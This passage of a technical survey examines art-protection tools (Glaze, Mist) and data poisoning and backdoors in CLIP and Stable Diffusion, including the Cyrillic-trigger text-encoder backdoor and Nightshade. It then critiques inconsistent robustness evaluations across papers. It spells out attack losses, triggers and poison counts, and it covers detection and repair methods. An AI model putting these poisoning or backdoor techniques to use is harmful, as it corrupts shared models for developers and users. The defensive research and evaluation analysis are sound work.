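Demonstrations of these tools often show a clean artwork, a protected version that looks almost the same, and a badly distorted imitation. Such a demonstration measures $S(m,x+\delta)$ for only one method $m$, and the copier's best result over all methods may be much better.

How well Glaze appears to protect art can depend heavily on the script used to train the imitating model. Glaze's developers had reported that imitation succeeded in 6% of cases with protected art and failed in 4% with unprotected art, which implies a success rate of at most 10% on Hönig and colleagues' scale. Hönig and colleagues measured 22% for quality and 31% for style using a standard public training script, without trying to get round the protection. The script from Glaze's developers used Stable Diffusion 1.5, although the Glaze paper named version 2.1, and it produced much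 worse imitations even from unprotected art. Poor imitation under that script is therefore weak evidence of protection.

Mist's apparent strength varies even more across training methods. Ordinary fine-tuning on Mist-protected art produced pictures that raters preferred for quality in only 9% of votes. DreamBooth on faces still reached an identity score of 0.51, against 0.63 for unprotected photographs. With textual inversion on cats, raters saw no significant difference. A claim that Mist "works" or "fails" therefore means little unless it names the training method, although the studies also used different subjects and judges, which may explain some of the variation.

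A fair test compares protected and unprotected images under each training recipe, and includes recipes that the protector did not use when making the perturbation. Without the unprotected comparison, a poor copy could mean that the protection worked, that the copier trained the model badly, or that the model can't draw the style at all.

### What the developers reply

IMPRESS, a purifier from 2023, appeared to defeat Glaze, but Glaze's developers objected that the evaluation relied on automatic scores and that IMPRESS did poorly on contemporary artists. Both objections were reasonable, and Hönig and colleagues designed their study to address them.

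Developers have also responded by releasing new versions. Glaze 2.0 and Mist v2 came out too late for the main study, so Hönig and colleagues tried them on one contemporary artist and inspected the results without using human raters. Both versions altered the pictures more visibly, and the upscaling method still produced close imitations. Glaze 2.1 followed, with changes aimed at the methods in the study, but Hönig and colleagues report no test of it. A version that resists four known methods is an improvement, but a broader claim would need testing by outside researchers using methods they chose after its release. Human raters, several training recipes and results for each artist would make such a test much more convincing. Glaze's closed code makes this testing harder, and its developers did not provide the code when Hönig and colleagues asked for it.

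A more modest argument is that imperfect protection is still useful if it makes copying harder. The title of the PhotoGuard paper, *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, makes only this claim. The figures without countermeasures support it for copiers who are careless or don't notice the protection. For anyone else, the extra effort looks small. UDAP takes about three seconds per picture on eight professional graphics cards, or under a minute for the 18 pictures in Hönig and colleagues' test, and the general redrawing models need no special skill.

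None of these studies measured how much effort or money copying takes. Researchers could test this directly by having people of ordinary skill imitate protected and unprotected artists, and recording their time, spending, number of attempts and how many gave up. Repeating the test a year later on the same published pictures would show how quickly the protection loses its effect. Even if protection made imitation much harder, the result would apply mainly to artists who protect everything from the start, since earlier pictures with weak or no protection make imitation easier.

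## What can poisoned training data do to CLIP and Stable Diffusion?

Glaze and Mist disrupt a small fine-tuning run on one artist's pictures, whereas data poisoning targets the shared model. The attacker plants examples in the training data, the developer trains as usual, and the finished model fails in a way the attacker chose.

### Why web data exposes both models

CLIP and Stable Diffusion were trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, far too many to check by hand. Anyone who posts a captioned picture online may contribute to the next model. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) shows how an attacker can deliberately get chosen pictures into a dataset. Curators often distribute a dataset as a list of links, so a picture can change after they list it and before a developer downloads it. Someone who buys an expired web domain controls every picture the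 list links to on that domain. The researchers studied ten popular datasets and supplied integrity checks for the most popular download tool. At the time, they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

Truong and colleagues point out that attackers can also upload tampered diffusion models to the open platforms where people share pretrained ones. Such an attacker has more control than one who only posts pictures, because they control the whole training process and not just the data.

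### How a wrong caption moves an image

Targeted poisoning changes the output for one input or concept, such as a particular photograph or the word "dog", while a backdoor changes it for any input that contains a trigger, such as a small patch in a picture or an odd character in a prompt.

Both can exploit CLIP's contrastive loss. Scale all embeddings to length 1. Write $v_j$ for the embedding of caption $j$ in the batch, and $p_j$ for the probability that the model gives that caption for image $i$. Lowering the image's part of the loss moves its embedding in the direction

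$$v_i-\sum_j p_j v_j$$

which is towards its own caption and away from the captions it currently fits. If an attacker posts a photograph of a cat with captions about basketball, training pulls that photograph's embedding towards basketball.

Training can also lower the loss by moving the caption's embedding instead of the image's, which doesn't help an attacker who wants the image misclassified. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) was the first paper to demonstrate these attacks on models like CLIP. To avoid this problem, it paired the image with many different captions that contained the target word. Training can fit all these pairs more easily by moving the one image embedding than by moving every caption embedding.

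To plant a backdoor, an attacker puts the same small patch on many different images and gives them all captions about the target. The patch is the only thing these images share, so the encoder learns to associate it with the target. In one poisoned model, pairs of images with the patch had an average cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for pairs of ordinary images.

| Attack | Training pairs | Poisoned pairs | Success rate |
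|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | 3 million | 3 (0.0001%) | 40% |
| Targeted poisoning | 15 million | 15 (0.0001%) | 20% |
| Backdoor | 3 million | 300 (0.01%) | 50% |

The success rate of targeted poisoning is the share of trained models that gave the chosen image the chosen label out of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Carlini and Terzis estimated it by training only 32 models, so part of the difference between 40% and 20% may be due to chance. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower clean accuracy.

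Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, repeated the backdoor attack at the same rate and measured 100% success. One possible reason is that they used captions like those in the zero-shot test, whereas Carlini and Terzis took theirs from the training data.

These models are much smaller and weaker than OpenAI's CLIP. Huang and colleagues' models labelled only about 17% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly. At CLIP's scale of 400 million pairs, the rates in the table would mean 400 poisoned pairs for targeted poisoning and 40,000 for a backdoor. The number needed may grow more slowly than the dataset. Carlini and Terzis found that 300 poisoned pairs produced an almost equally strong backdoor in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million pairs. With only 75 poisoned pairs, the backdoor weakened when the dataset exceeded a million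 pairs.

A backdoor can also arise by accident. Huang and colleagues found 798 nearly identical pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption, in the popular dataset CC3M. They then searched for an image pattern that would make a publicly released OpenCLIP model match images to that caption, and the pattern they found worked on 98.92% of ImageNet test images. This success rate alone is weak evidence of a backdoor, however, because an optimised pattern can also mislead an undefended CLIP encoder that nobody has poisoned.

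### A backdoor in Stable Diffusion's text encoder

In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) planted backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 by changing only its CLIP text encoder. The attacker downloads the encoder, fine-tunes it and offers the altered copy to others, without needing access to the original training data.

Let $\psi_0$ be the original encoder and $\psi_\theta$ the altered one. For an ordinary prompt $S$, write $S\oplus\tau$ for the same prompt with the trigger, and $S^*$ for the text the attacker wants the generator to follow. The loss is

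$$L=-\mathbb{E}_S\big[\cos(\psi_\theta(S),\psi_0(S))\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_S\big[\cos(\psi_\theta(S\oplus\tau),\psi_0(S^*))\big]$$

The first term keeps the embeddings of ordinary prompts unchanged, and the second moves the embeddings of prompts containing the trigger to the target embedding. The U-Net still receives embeddings like those it was trained on, so it needs no further training.

The trigger for a backdoor can be a Cyrillic "о" in place of the Latin letter, which looks the same to a person but has a different character code. In one example, this turns a request for boats on a lake into a picture of the singer Rick Astley. In most cases one changed character was enough, though some prompts needed more. Planting one backdoor took about 100 seconds on a single graphics card, and using more than 3,200 altered prompts did not improve the results.

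A backdoor can be subtler than this, and a user might never suspect it. *PEPPER* (2025), which proposes a defence, gives the example of a model that adds a McDonald's logo whenever the prompt contains "delicious burger".

### Poisoning a concept with Nightshade

In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) describe an attack that needs neither a trigger nor access to the training process. It relies on the fact that even a huge dataset contains few pictures of any one thing. In LAION-Aesthetic, which has 600 million image-caption pairs, more than 92% of the concepts they counted appear in under 0.04% of captions.

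A simple way to poison training data is to mislabel pictures, for example by captioning cats as dogs. Adding 1,000 mislabelled image-caption pairs to Stable Diffusion's training data made it draw the wrong thing over 90% of the time, but a filter that checks whether captions fit their pictures caught 89% of the pairs.

Nightshade instead starts with a real photograph of a dog and its correct caption. It changes the photograph slightly, as Glaze does, so that the image generator's encoder maps it close to a generated picture of a cat. All the generated cats are typical examples, so the poisoned photographs change the model in the same way. Fifty poisoned photographs were enough for a success rate of 70–80%, and 200 for more than 84%. When Shan and colleagues adapted Glaze for this purpose, it needed 800.

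An attack counts as successful here if a CLIP classifier labels the image as something other than the requested concept, so when the prompt asks for a dog, a badly drawn dog may count as well as a cat. Unpoisoned models score up to 8% by this measure. Shan and colleagues also found a strong effect when they asked 185 people to judge how well the images matched the prompts.

The small number of poisoned pictures needed depends on how the models were updated. For SDXL and two other pretrained models, Shan and colleagues continued training on only 100,000 new clean pairs. If a concept appears in 0.04% of captions, those pairs include about 40 pictures of it, fewer than the 50 or 200 poisoned ones. For a smaller model trained from scratch, the attack needed poison equal to about 2% of the clean data related to the concept. Stable Diffusion's original training data contained an average of 986,000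 related pictures per concept, so the same percentage would mean about 20,000 poisoned pictures. This extrapolation suggests that poisoning an update is much easier than poisoning the original training run.

Poisoning one concept also damages related ones. With 200 poisoned pictures in SDXL's training data, the attack's success rate was 94% for the concepts closest to the poisoned one, 79% for those somewhat further away and 5% for unrelated ones. If "dog" is poisoned, someone who asks for a "puppy" will probably still get the wrong animal.

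Poisoning 250 concepts with 100 pictures each damaged SDXL's output in general, raising FID from 15.0 to 39.6. The 25,000 poisoned pictures were mixed with 100,000 clean ones, so they made up a fifth of the new data.

Shan and colleagues present Nightshade as a way for artists to deter companies from using their work without permission. People downloaded it 250,000 times in its first five days. In Shan and colleagues' tests, the caption filter caught 47% of Nightshade pictures. LightShed, a removal tool, later caught far more.

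### Why a backdoor needs two measurements

A successful backdoor works when the trigger is present and is hard to notice when it is absent. Researchers therefore report clean accuracy together with the ASR on images that contain the trigger. For a classifier $C$, a target label $y^*$ and $n$ test images whose true labels differ from the target, this ASR is

$$\text{ASR}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf{1}[C(x_i\oplus\tau)=y^*] $$

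where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Evaluating a backdoor requires both the attack success rate (ASR) and accuracy on clean inputs. A classifier that answers "banana" to every input has an ASR of 100% for "banana" but is obviously broken, while a model with a perfect backdoor can match an ordinary one on clean accuracy. Struppek and colleagues used other measures to check both attack success and normal behaviour in text encoders. With 32 backdoors in one encoder, the triggers still produced the intended pictures, and zero-shot accuracy on ordinary images fell only slightly from the original 69.82%.

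Defences should also be tested on both clean and triggered images. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) presents a backdoor that becomes active when a user fine-tunes the encoder. On a ResNet-50 encoder, an input filter called DeDe appeared to cut the backdoor's attack success rate from 87.05% to 17.68%. But the filter accepted only 21.19% of clean images, and the backdoor still worked on 95.56% of the triggered images that got through.

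Even the two measurements together can miss a failed repair. If a repaired model labels every cat image containing the trigger "lorry" instead of "banana", its ASR for "banana" is zero. Measuring accuracy on triggered images would reveal the problem.

### Replacing captions during training

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, try to separate poisoned images from their captions before CLIP learns from them. Their method, OTCCLIP, gives each image the best-fitting caption from a random pool. Earlier methods compared one embedding for the whole image with one for the whole caption. OTCCLIP compares image patches with words. With $S_{uv}$ for the similarity between patch $u$ and token $v$, the cost of a caption is

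$$\min_T \sum_{u,v}T_{uv}(1-S_{uv})$$

apart from a smoothing term. $T_{uv}$ says how much of patch $u$ to match with token $v$, and every patch and token must be fully matched. A caption about basketball has a high cost for a picture of a cat, so the cat will probably get a different caption.

Zhang and colleagues report that OTCCLIP reduced ASR to 0% in most cases and that models trained with it classified ordinary images better than those trained with earlier defences. Their threat model, taken from earlier work, assumes the attacker knows the training algorithm, but its poisoned pairs are not designed to get past the caption matching. Poisoned images with correct captions may be harder to defend against. If the attacker puts the patch only on real pictures of bananas, the best-matching new caption may still mention bananas and preserve the link between patch and label. Huang and colleagues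 poisoned 0.07% of the data with a backdoor of this kind and reached 95.0% ASR on an undefended ResNet-50 model.

### Repairing a model by fine-tuning

Someone who downloads a trained model can't change its original training, but fine-tuning it on clean image-text pairs may weaken a backdoor. However, *Neural Antidote* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning and CleanCLIP, an established repair method, only partly remove the model's attention to the trigger.

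*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) first tries to reconstruct the trigger. For every class, it searches for a change that makes unrelated images look like that class, then picks the class with the most abnormal result. It adds the reconstructed trigger to clean images and fine-tunes the model to label them correctly. This reduced the attack success rate to below 10%.

*Poison-then-Hide* independently tests this repair, adapted to fully fine-tuned models. CLIP-Inspector flagged all five backdoored CLIP models. After the repair, ASR was 2.15% and clean accuracy was almost unchanged at 95.07%. Before any defence, the backdoor's average ASR in CLIP was 53.42%, lower than in ResNet-50, so the repair had less to remove.

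Neither result covers a trigger designed to defeat the reconstruction. An attacker who knew the method could try to make the target class look no more abnormal than the others. *Perturb and Recover* (2024) avoids this weakness because it doesn't search for a trigger. It trains both encoders to move their embeddings away from the poisoned model's, while CLIP's usual loss on clean data restores their accuracy.

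### Finding poisoned pairs in a dataset

Huang and colleagues train a CLIP model on the suspect data and then look for images whose embeddings are unusually isolated. They compare each image with a random batch of 1,024. If one pair in 10,000 is poisoned, there is a 90% chance that a poisoned image is the only one in its batch ($0.9999^{1023}\approx0.90$). The trigger sets it apart from the clean images, so its nearest neighbours are far away. One of their scores compares this distance with the same distance for the neighbours:

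$$\text{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac1k\sum_{o\in \text{NN}_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

Here $\text{NN}_k(q)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of $q$, and $d_k$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest. A score well above 1 is suspicious.

With the patch trigger, a poisoned image scored higher than a clean one 99.86% of the time using a ResNet-50 encoder and 96.42% using ViT-B/16. Removing the most suspicious 10% of CC3M and retraining reduced the attack success rate to below 1% for most triggers, with little effect on clean accuracy. At a poison rate of 0.01%, about 999 of every 1,000 removed pairs are harmless, but many of those were useless anyway, such as placeholders for missing pictures. Training the first model took about 100 GPU-hours, and scoring took another 15 minutes on four GPUs.

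The main tests used existing triggers that were not designed to evade this detector. An attacker who knew about it could try to make poisoned images less isolated. Poisoned images with correct captions are already less isolated. With ViT-B/16, the detector scored such an image higher than a clean one only 71.48% of the time, although that backdoor was also weak, with an attack success rate of 19.0%.

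### Checking prompts for triggers

Recent defences for image generators try to detect or disrupt the trigger when someone uses the model. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) and *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) both assume that the user has the model's weights and a few harmless prompts but knows nothing about the attack. They look for prompts that cause abnormal calculations inside the model. *PEPPER* instead rewrites the prompt to break up the trigger. Making prompts longer and more detailed weakened the backdoors, but replacing words with synonyms was not enough.

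These defences can miss triggers that are not in the prompt. *BadBlocks* (2025) describes an earlier attack, Gungnir, that uses the style of an input picture as the trigger. Rewording the prompt is also unlikely to help against Nightshade, because the damage spreads to related words.

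## Why do papers report different figures for the same defence?

TeCoA, the first method for fine-tuning CLIP on attacked images, is a baseline in most later papers, but its published results differ widely from one test to another. Xing and colleagues measured an average robust accuracy of 26.09%, Dong and colleagues measured 37.62%, and Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured 48.2%. (This is a different Nie from the one behind DiffPure.) The last paper, *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, introduces R-Adapt, a defence that keeps CLIP's weights fixed, blurs each image slightly and replaces most or all of the first attention layer's output with a fixed pattern.

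| | Xing and colleagues | Dong and colleagues | R-Adapt paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | Probably ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/32 | Probably ViT-L/14 |
| Training images | TinyImageNet | ImageNet | ImageNet |
| Training budget | 1/255 | 1/255 | 4/255 |
| Attack in the test | CW, 10 steps | AutoAttack | APGD with cross-entropy |
| Test budget | 1/255 | 1/255 | 4/255 |
| Test datasets | 16 | The same without Country211 | The same 16 |
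| TeCoA's clean accuracy | 40.25% | 52.62% | 49.6% |
| TeCoA's robust accuracy | 26.09% | 37.62% | 48.2% |

Two of the backbones are inferred. Xing and colleagues probably used ViT-B/32, because their clean accuracies for undefended CLIP on food, pets, aircraft and general objects match Fu's figures for that model to one decimal place. The R-Adapt paper probably used a different base-size model. Undefended CLIP averages 69.8% there, on the same 16 datasets where Xing and colleagues found 61.51%, and one of the paper's analyses covers "the first 12 blocks" of the encoder, which is all that a base-size model has.

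### From 26% to 38%

The choice of attack explains almost none of the first gap, since TeCoA scored 37.85% under CW and 37.62% under AutoAttack in Dong and colleagues' tests. The choice of datasets explains a little more. TeCoA scored only 1.46% on Country211 in Xing and colleagues' test, and leaving that dataset out raises its average from 26.09% to 27.73%, which closes 1.6 of the 11.5 points.

Both papers list PGD results for every dataset, so these can be used to examine the rest of the difference. ImageNet favours an encoder trained on it, so it is fairer to leave that dataset out too. On the remaining 14 datasets, TeCoA averages 28.9% under PGD in one paper and 38.7% in the other, still a gap of almost ten percentage points.

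Differences in training data are the most obvious cause. TinyImageNet has 200 classes, whereas ImageNet has 1,000, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. On the dataset of cat and dog breeds, TeCoA's accuracy was 38.35% after training on TinyImageNet and 62.80% after training on ImageNet. The training recipes also differed. Xing and colleagues attacked each training image with two steps of PGD, and Dong and colleagues used three.

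But some of the gap has nothing to do with TeCoA. Undefended CLIP has had no fine-tuning, so its scores should be roughly the same in both papers. On the 15 datasets they share, its accuracy averaged 2.9% after ten steps of PGD in Xing and colleagues' test and 7.2% after twenty steps in Dong and colleagues', even though extra steps should not make a model more accurate. On STL-10, the two figures are 11.0% and 38.5%.

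The difference may come from how each group prepares small images. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 contain pictures much smaller than CLIP's input, and together they account for about two thirds of the disagreement over undefended CLIP and 40% of the remaining gap for TeCoA. A CIFAR picture has 3,072 pixel values, but 150,528 once it is enlarged to 224 by 224. An attacker who may change the picture only before it is enlarged controls far fewer values, so a budget of 1/255 does not fully describe an attack. Xing and colleagues mention that preprocessing significantly affected the results of fine-tuned models on these same three datasets. Neither paper's figures show which step caused the difference, so this explanation remains a guess.

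Even the ranking of two methods can depend on the set-up. In Dong and colleagues' AutoAttack tests, TeCoA was slightly ahead of FARE at 1/255 (37.62% to 37.18%) but behind it at 2/255 (25.33% to 27.18%). In Xing and colleagues' tests of models trained on TinyImageNet, TeCoA was more than six points ahead of FARE under PGD at 1/255.

### Why 48% is the odd one out

The R-Adapt paper reports the highest of the three figures, although its attack had four times the budget. A fair comparison needs other results for TeCoA trained and tested at 4/255. The third row below comes from the experiments that introduced FARE.

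| Test of TeCoA at 4/255 | Backbone | Clean | Robust | Share of clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues, PGD | Probably ViT-B/32 | 35.57% | 10.03% | 72% |
| Dong and colleagues, AutoAttack | ViT-B/32 | 37.67% | 12.96% | 66% |
| FARE's original experiments, two APGD attacks | ViT-L/14 | 54.2% | 31.9% | 41% |
| R-Adapt paper, one APGD attack | Probably ViT-L/14 | 49.6% | 48.2% | 3% |

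A larger backbone may explain much of the rise from 13% to 32%, though FARE's experiments used a partly different set of 13 datasets. It cannot explain the last row, where TeCoA loses 1.4 points to an attack that lowered a similar encoder's score by 22 points elsewhere. The label "AutoAttack" in the R-Adapt paper's main table doesn't help explain the difference, since the figures under it match those given elsewhere for APGD with cross-entropy alone. The paper also lists separate results for AutoAttack's other components, but the combined figure can be no higher than the lowest result for any component.

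Other results in the same paper also suggest that the attack on the defended models was weak. R-Adapt's blur filter alone raises accuracy on Caltech256, a dataset of general objects, from 0.0% to 57.5% at 4/255. An attacker can compute gradients through a blur filter, so it should give much less protection than this in a white-box test. The training-free version of R-Adapt also scores higher under APGD (48.4%) than under plain PGD (39.2%), although APGD is normally the stronger attack.

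These results would make sense if the attacked images were made against undefended CLIP and then shown to every defence. Undefended CLIP would fall to zero, as it does in the paper. Hardened encoders would be barely affected, as happened when LLaVA with a hardened encoder received images prepared against the original one. The paper doesn't explain the small losses, and some other fault in the attack could also cause them. In either case, 48.2% is not comparable with the other two figures, and the 57.2% that the paper reports for the best version of R-Adapt should be treated with the same caution.

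### A different metric can reverse the ranking

Papers that agree on every measurement can still disagree on which defence is better. In Xing and colleagues' CW test, TTC, which counterattacks each image at prediction time, had 38.17% robust accuracy to TeCoA's 26.09%. Their clean accuracies were 59.75% and 40.25%. Someone who prefers attack success rates might divide:

$$1-\frac{38.17}{59.75} = 36.1\%,\qquad 1-\frac{26.09}{40.25} = 35.2\%$$

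Measured by attack success rate, TeCoA is slightly ahead. It misclassifies far more unaltered images, which leaves the attack fewer correct answers to change. A model that classified only 2% of images correctly, and kept all of those correct under attack, would have the best possible attack success rate, zero, despite being useless in practice.

The division assumes that every image classified correctly under attack was also classified correctly without one. Write $c$ for clean accuracy, $r$ for robust accuracy and $u$ for the share of all test images that the model gets wrong when clean and right under attack. The attack succeeds on the images that were right and are now wrong, so

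$$\text{ASR} = \frac{c-(r-u)}{c} = 1-\frac{r}{c}+\frac{u}{c}$$

and the division sets $u$ to zero. TTC breaks this assumption on PCAM, the two-class set of tissue images, where it scored 52.86% under attack and 52.73% without one. The estimated success rate there is slightly below zero, which is impossible. At least 0.13% of the PCAM images must have gone from wrong to right, and the true share may be much larger, because these two totals reveal only the difference between gains and losses. Every point of $u$ in the overall average would add 1.7 points to TTC's success rate. For TeCoA the assumption is safer, since its predictions contain no randomness and the attack works directly against them.

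The order of averaging and dividing also matters. The calculation above divides one average by another, which gives more weight to datasets on which a model is accurate. Calculating a success rate for each of the 16 datasets and then averaging them gives 37.2% for TTC and 41.2% for TeCoA, which puts TTC ahead again. TeCoA does badly by this method because datasets it can hardly classify, such as aircraft (5.31% clean accuracy), count as much as the easy ones.

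None of the three comparisons shows which defence is more robust, because the attack on TTC ignored the counterattack. They do show that a success rate reported without its counts can make either defence look better. Reporting the number of test images, the number classified correctly when clean, and the number classified correctly both before and after the attack would remove any ambiguity in the arithmetic.

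### What an average over datasets hides

PCAM has another effect on these averages. Guessing gives about 50% accuracy on this dataset, but the CW attack cut undefended CLIP to 0.10%. Any defence that disrupts the attack will raise accuracy to about 50%, even if it recovers no information about the tissue.

TTC's accuracy on PCAM is little better than a coin flip, but its 52.76-point gain there supplies 3.3 points, about a tenth, of its average gain of 34.63 points over the 16 datasets. PCAM distorts the average more at larger attack budgets, where most other accuracies are near zero. TeCoA's average of 10.03% at 4/255 includes 44.13% on PCAM and falls to 7.8% without it.

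A simple correction measures how far accuracy rises above chance. For $K$ equally common classes, it is

$$\frac{r-1/K}{1-1/K}$$

This turns TTC's 52.86% on PCAM into 5.7%, and TeCoA's 48.29% into −3.4%. It makes little difference for datasets with a hundred classes or more. EuroSAT, a set of satellite images with ten classes, is a borderline case. Guessing would give about 10% on it, and TeCoA scored 16.58% on clean images and 11.66% under attack.

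Including PCAM reduces the average gap between two papers' results for TeCoA. Under PGD at 1/255, TeCoA kept 48.24% accuracy on PCAM in Xing and colleagues' test and 26.81% in Dong and colleagues'. PCAM is the only shared dataset on which Dong and colleagues report the lower figure, so leaving it out widens the average gap from 9.9 points across 14 datasets to 12.3 across 13.

Results can also vary from run to run, which an average alone doesn't show. Xing and colleagues tested TTE, a defence that combines CLIP's predictions for flipped and cropped copies of the image. Over three runs under PGD, its average accuracy was 33.28% with a standard deviation of 3.98 points, and on the pets dataset the standard deviation was 7.30 points. TTC's average varied by only 0.02 points. Two groups could therefore follow identical instructions for TTE and publish figures several points apart, but a one-point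 gap for TTC would need another explanation.

### Baselines taken from earlier papers

A new paper usually compares its method with five or ten older ones. Rerunning them all takes time, and copying published figures is reasonable if the settings match. Fu's results for undefended ViT-B/32 on food photographs and general objects match Xing and colleagues' figures to one decimal place, both clean and under attack. Clean accuracy involves no chance, so anyone with the same weights, class texts and preprocessing will get the same number. The matching attacked figures suggest shared code or copied results, but this is harmless because both papers used ten steps of PGD at 1/255.

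A reported figure is harder to judge when the baseline is a defence with its own settings. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (CSR; Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Backdoor as Probe* (BaP; Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) both propose test-time defences for CLIP. CSR compares each image with a blurred copy and corrects the image if the two embeddings differ too much. BaP edits CLIP so that attacked images trigger a harmless internal signal, then corrects the images that trigger it. The papers share four authors, and both use 16 datasets and compare their method with TTC.

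*Backdoor as Probe* (BaP) describes all its baselines as "implemented with their original hyperparameter settings". This suggests new runs, but some figures could still have been carried over from the group's earlier work. Both papers' main tests include PGD at 1/255, but CSR's headline comparison under "AutoAttack" uses APGD at 4/255, while BaP's default is 50 steps of targeted APGD at 1/255. Any AutoAttack figure copied from one paper to the other would therefore need checking, even if the PGD figures could be shared.

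Random variation between runs can help detect copied results. If a defence's accuracy on one dataset varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, two independent runs would match to the second decimal place only about once in a hundred times. If two papers' tables match this closely on TTC for several datasets, either one table was copied from the other or both papers used the same code with the same random numbers, and in either case the match doesn't count as a second measurement. The R-Adapt paper also comes from this group, so agreement among the three would be weaker support than agreement between unrelated groups.

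Rerunning a baseline with its original settings doesn't guarantee a fair test. TTC decides whether to counterattack an image by measuring how far random noise moves its embedding. Xing and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.2 for this movement using clean images, and showed how much the results depend on it.

| TTC's threshold | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 61.46% | 18.14% |
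| 0.15 | 61.00% | 31.84% |
| 0.20 | 59.75% | 39.17% |
| 0.25 | 57.31% | 42.62% |
| 0.40 | 47.75% | 44.52% |

TTC's threshold of 0.2 may have a different effect on another encoder, which may respond more or less strongly to noise. BaP's main test uses ViT-B/16, while TTC's threshold was probably set for ViT-B/32. If noise typically moved the new encoder's output half as far, a threshold of 0.2 would act like 0.4 on the old one, with more robustness and much lower clean accuracy. If noise moved it twice as far, 0.2 would act like 0.1, and TTC would lose more than half of its robust accuracy. BaP, by contrast, takes its trigger from 1,000 ImageNet pictures attacked with ten steps of PGD at 1/255, the same attack and budget as in its main test. It would be fairer to choose TTC's threshold again for the new encoder, using Xing and colleagues' procedure.

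"Original settings" can also be ambiguous when a defence uses different settings for different attack strengths. TTC used two counterattack steps for attacks at 1/255 and five at 4/255, where it kept 20.63% accuracy under PGD. The CSR paper describes TTC as collapsing under APGD at 4/255. The stronger attack may be the reason, but the result could also depend on whether TTC took two steps or five.

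Copied figures also go out of date. DiffPure's original ImageNet result was already outdated when CLIPure used it. If an attack has since broken the baseline defence, its old figure makes a new defence look worse by comparison and overstates the field's progress.

### The same problem with image generators

Tests of image generators have even more settings. UCE, the one-step method for concept erasure, shows how far results can spread.

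| Test of UCE | Model | Concepts erased | Concept still present, plain prompts | Concept still present, learned embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Ten objects and three artistic styles | 4.4% | 71.2% |
| Weng and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Ten everyday objects | 18.5% | 90.4% |
| Chatthee and colleagues | FLUX | A politician, a style and a cartoon character | 33% | Not tested |

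The first two rows are for the same model, but their figures on plain prompts differ by a factor of four. Weng and colleagues used an object detector, which can find a small airplane in a corner of the picture, while Lu and colleagues used a classifier, which has to recognise the concept from the whole picture. The two groups also tested different concepts, and some are easier to erase than others.

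Chen and colleagues measured UCE differently, by the fall in the number of unsafe pictures, which was 26%. In Weng and colleagues' study, the unedited model drew the object in 96.1% of pictures and UCE's version in 18.5%, a fall of 81%. Both studies used the same version of Stable Diffusion, but Weng and colleagues tested the removal of everyday objects. Chen and colleagues erased three broad themes at once, and their test prompts often did not name what the picture would show. Both figures can be right because the tasks differ so much.

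The two conflicting tests of Receler on birds are harder to reconcile because they used different base models, prompts and detectors. Running both sets of prompts on both versions of Stable Diffusion, with one detector, would separate the effect of the prompts from that of the model. This would take four runs per concept.

Small choices multiply. Suppose that a nudity detector flags 12% of an edited model's pictures at a threshold of 0.45 and 4% at 0.8. A researcher who uses the higher threshold and one picture per prompt reports a success rate of 4%. Another uses the lower threshold, generates four pictures per prompt and counts a prompt as a success if any of them is flagged. If the pictures are independent, that rate is

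$$1-0.88^4 \approx 40\%$$

The two researchers tested the same weights with the same prompts, but their results differ by a factor of ten. Reporting the unedited model's rate under each procedure would show that the procedures differ, because that rate would also be higher under the one that gave the higher result. This baseline is useful even when the settings match. In Cai and colleagues' tests on SDXL, attack success rates before any defence ranged from 34% to 71% across prompt sets, so a rate of 20% afterwards could be a modest improvement or a large one.

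### What a shared benchmark can fix

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers that began in 2020, removes many of these differences. For per-pixel changes, it tests models with a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet, always using the standard version of AutoAttack. It also provides the weights of many listed models in a common format, so anyone can repeat a test or try a new attack.

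Its rules exclude defences whose gradients are generally zero, those that make random choices at prediction time, and those that solve an optimisation problem for each input. AutoAttack's result would be weak evidence of such models' robustness. These rules exclude nearly every test-time defence for CLIP. TTC, ReACT-CLIP and DiffPure use random noise, while R-TPT, CLIPure, CSR and BaP run an optimisation for each image or for each image flagged as suspicious. Encoders from TeCoA, FARE or TRAG would qualify once someone had fixed the class texts. R-Adapt apparently would too, because after its one-off setup it has no random step and no optimisation at prediction time. Running standard AutoAttack through R-Adapt's filter and fixed pattern would show whether the doubts about its figures are justified.

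A leaderboard like RobustBench would cover only part of what CLIP papers claim. RobustBench ranks models on one dataset at a time and doesn't average results over unseen datasets. Its perturbation budget for ImageNet is four times the one many CLIP papers use. It also doesn't test altered text, assistants such as LLaVA, or image generators. For generators, JailbreakDiffBench comes closest to a shared benchmark because it fixes the prompts, filters and judge, but its results hold only for that judge's definition of harm.

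Adaptive attacks are much harder to standardise. A benchmark with a fixed set of attacks $S$ measures, for a defence $D$ and $n$ test images,

$$R_S(D) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \min_{a\in S}\ \mathbf{1}\big[D(a(x_i))=y_i\big]$$

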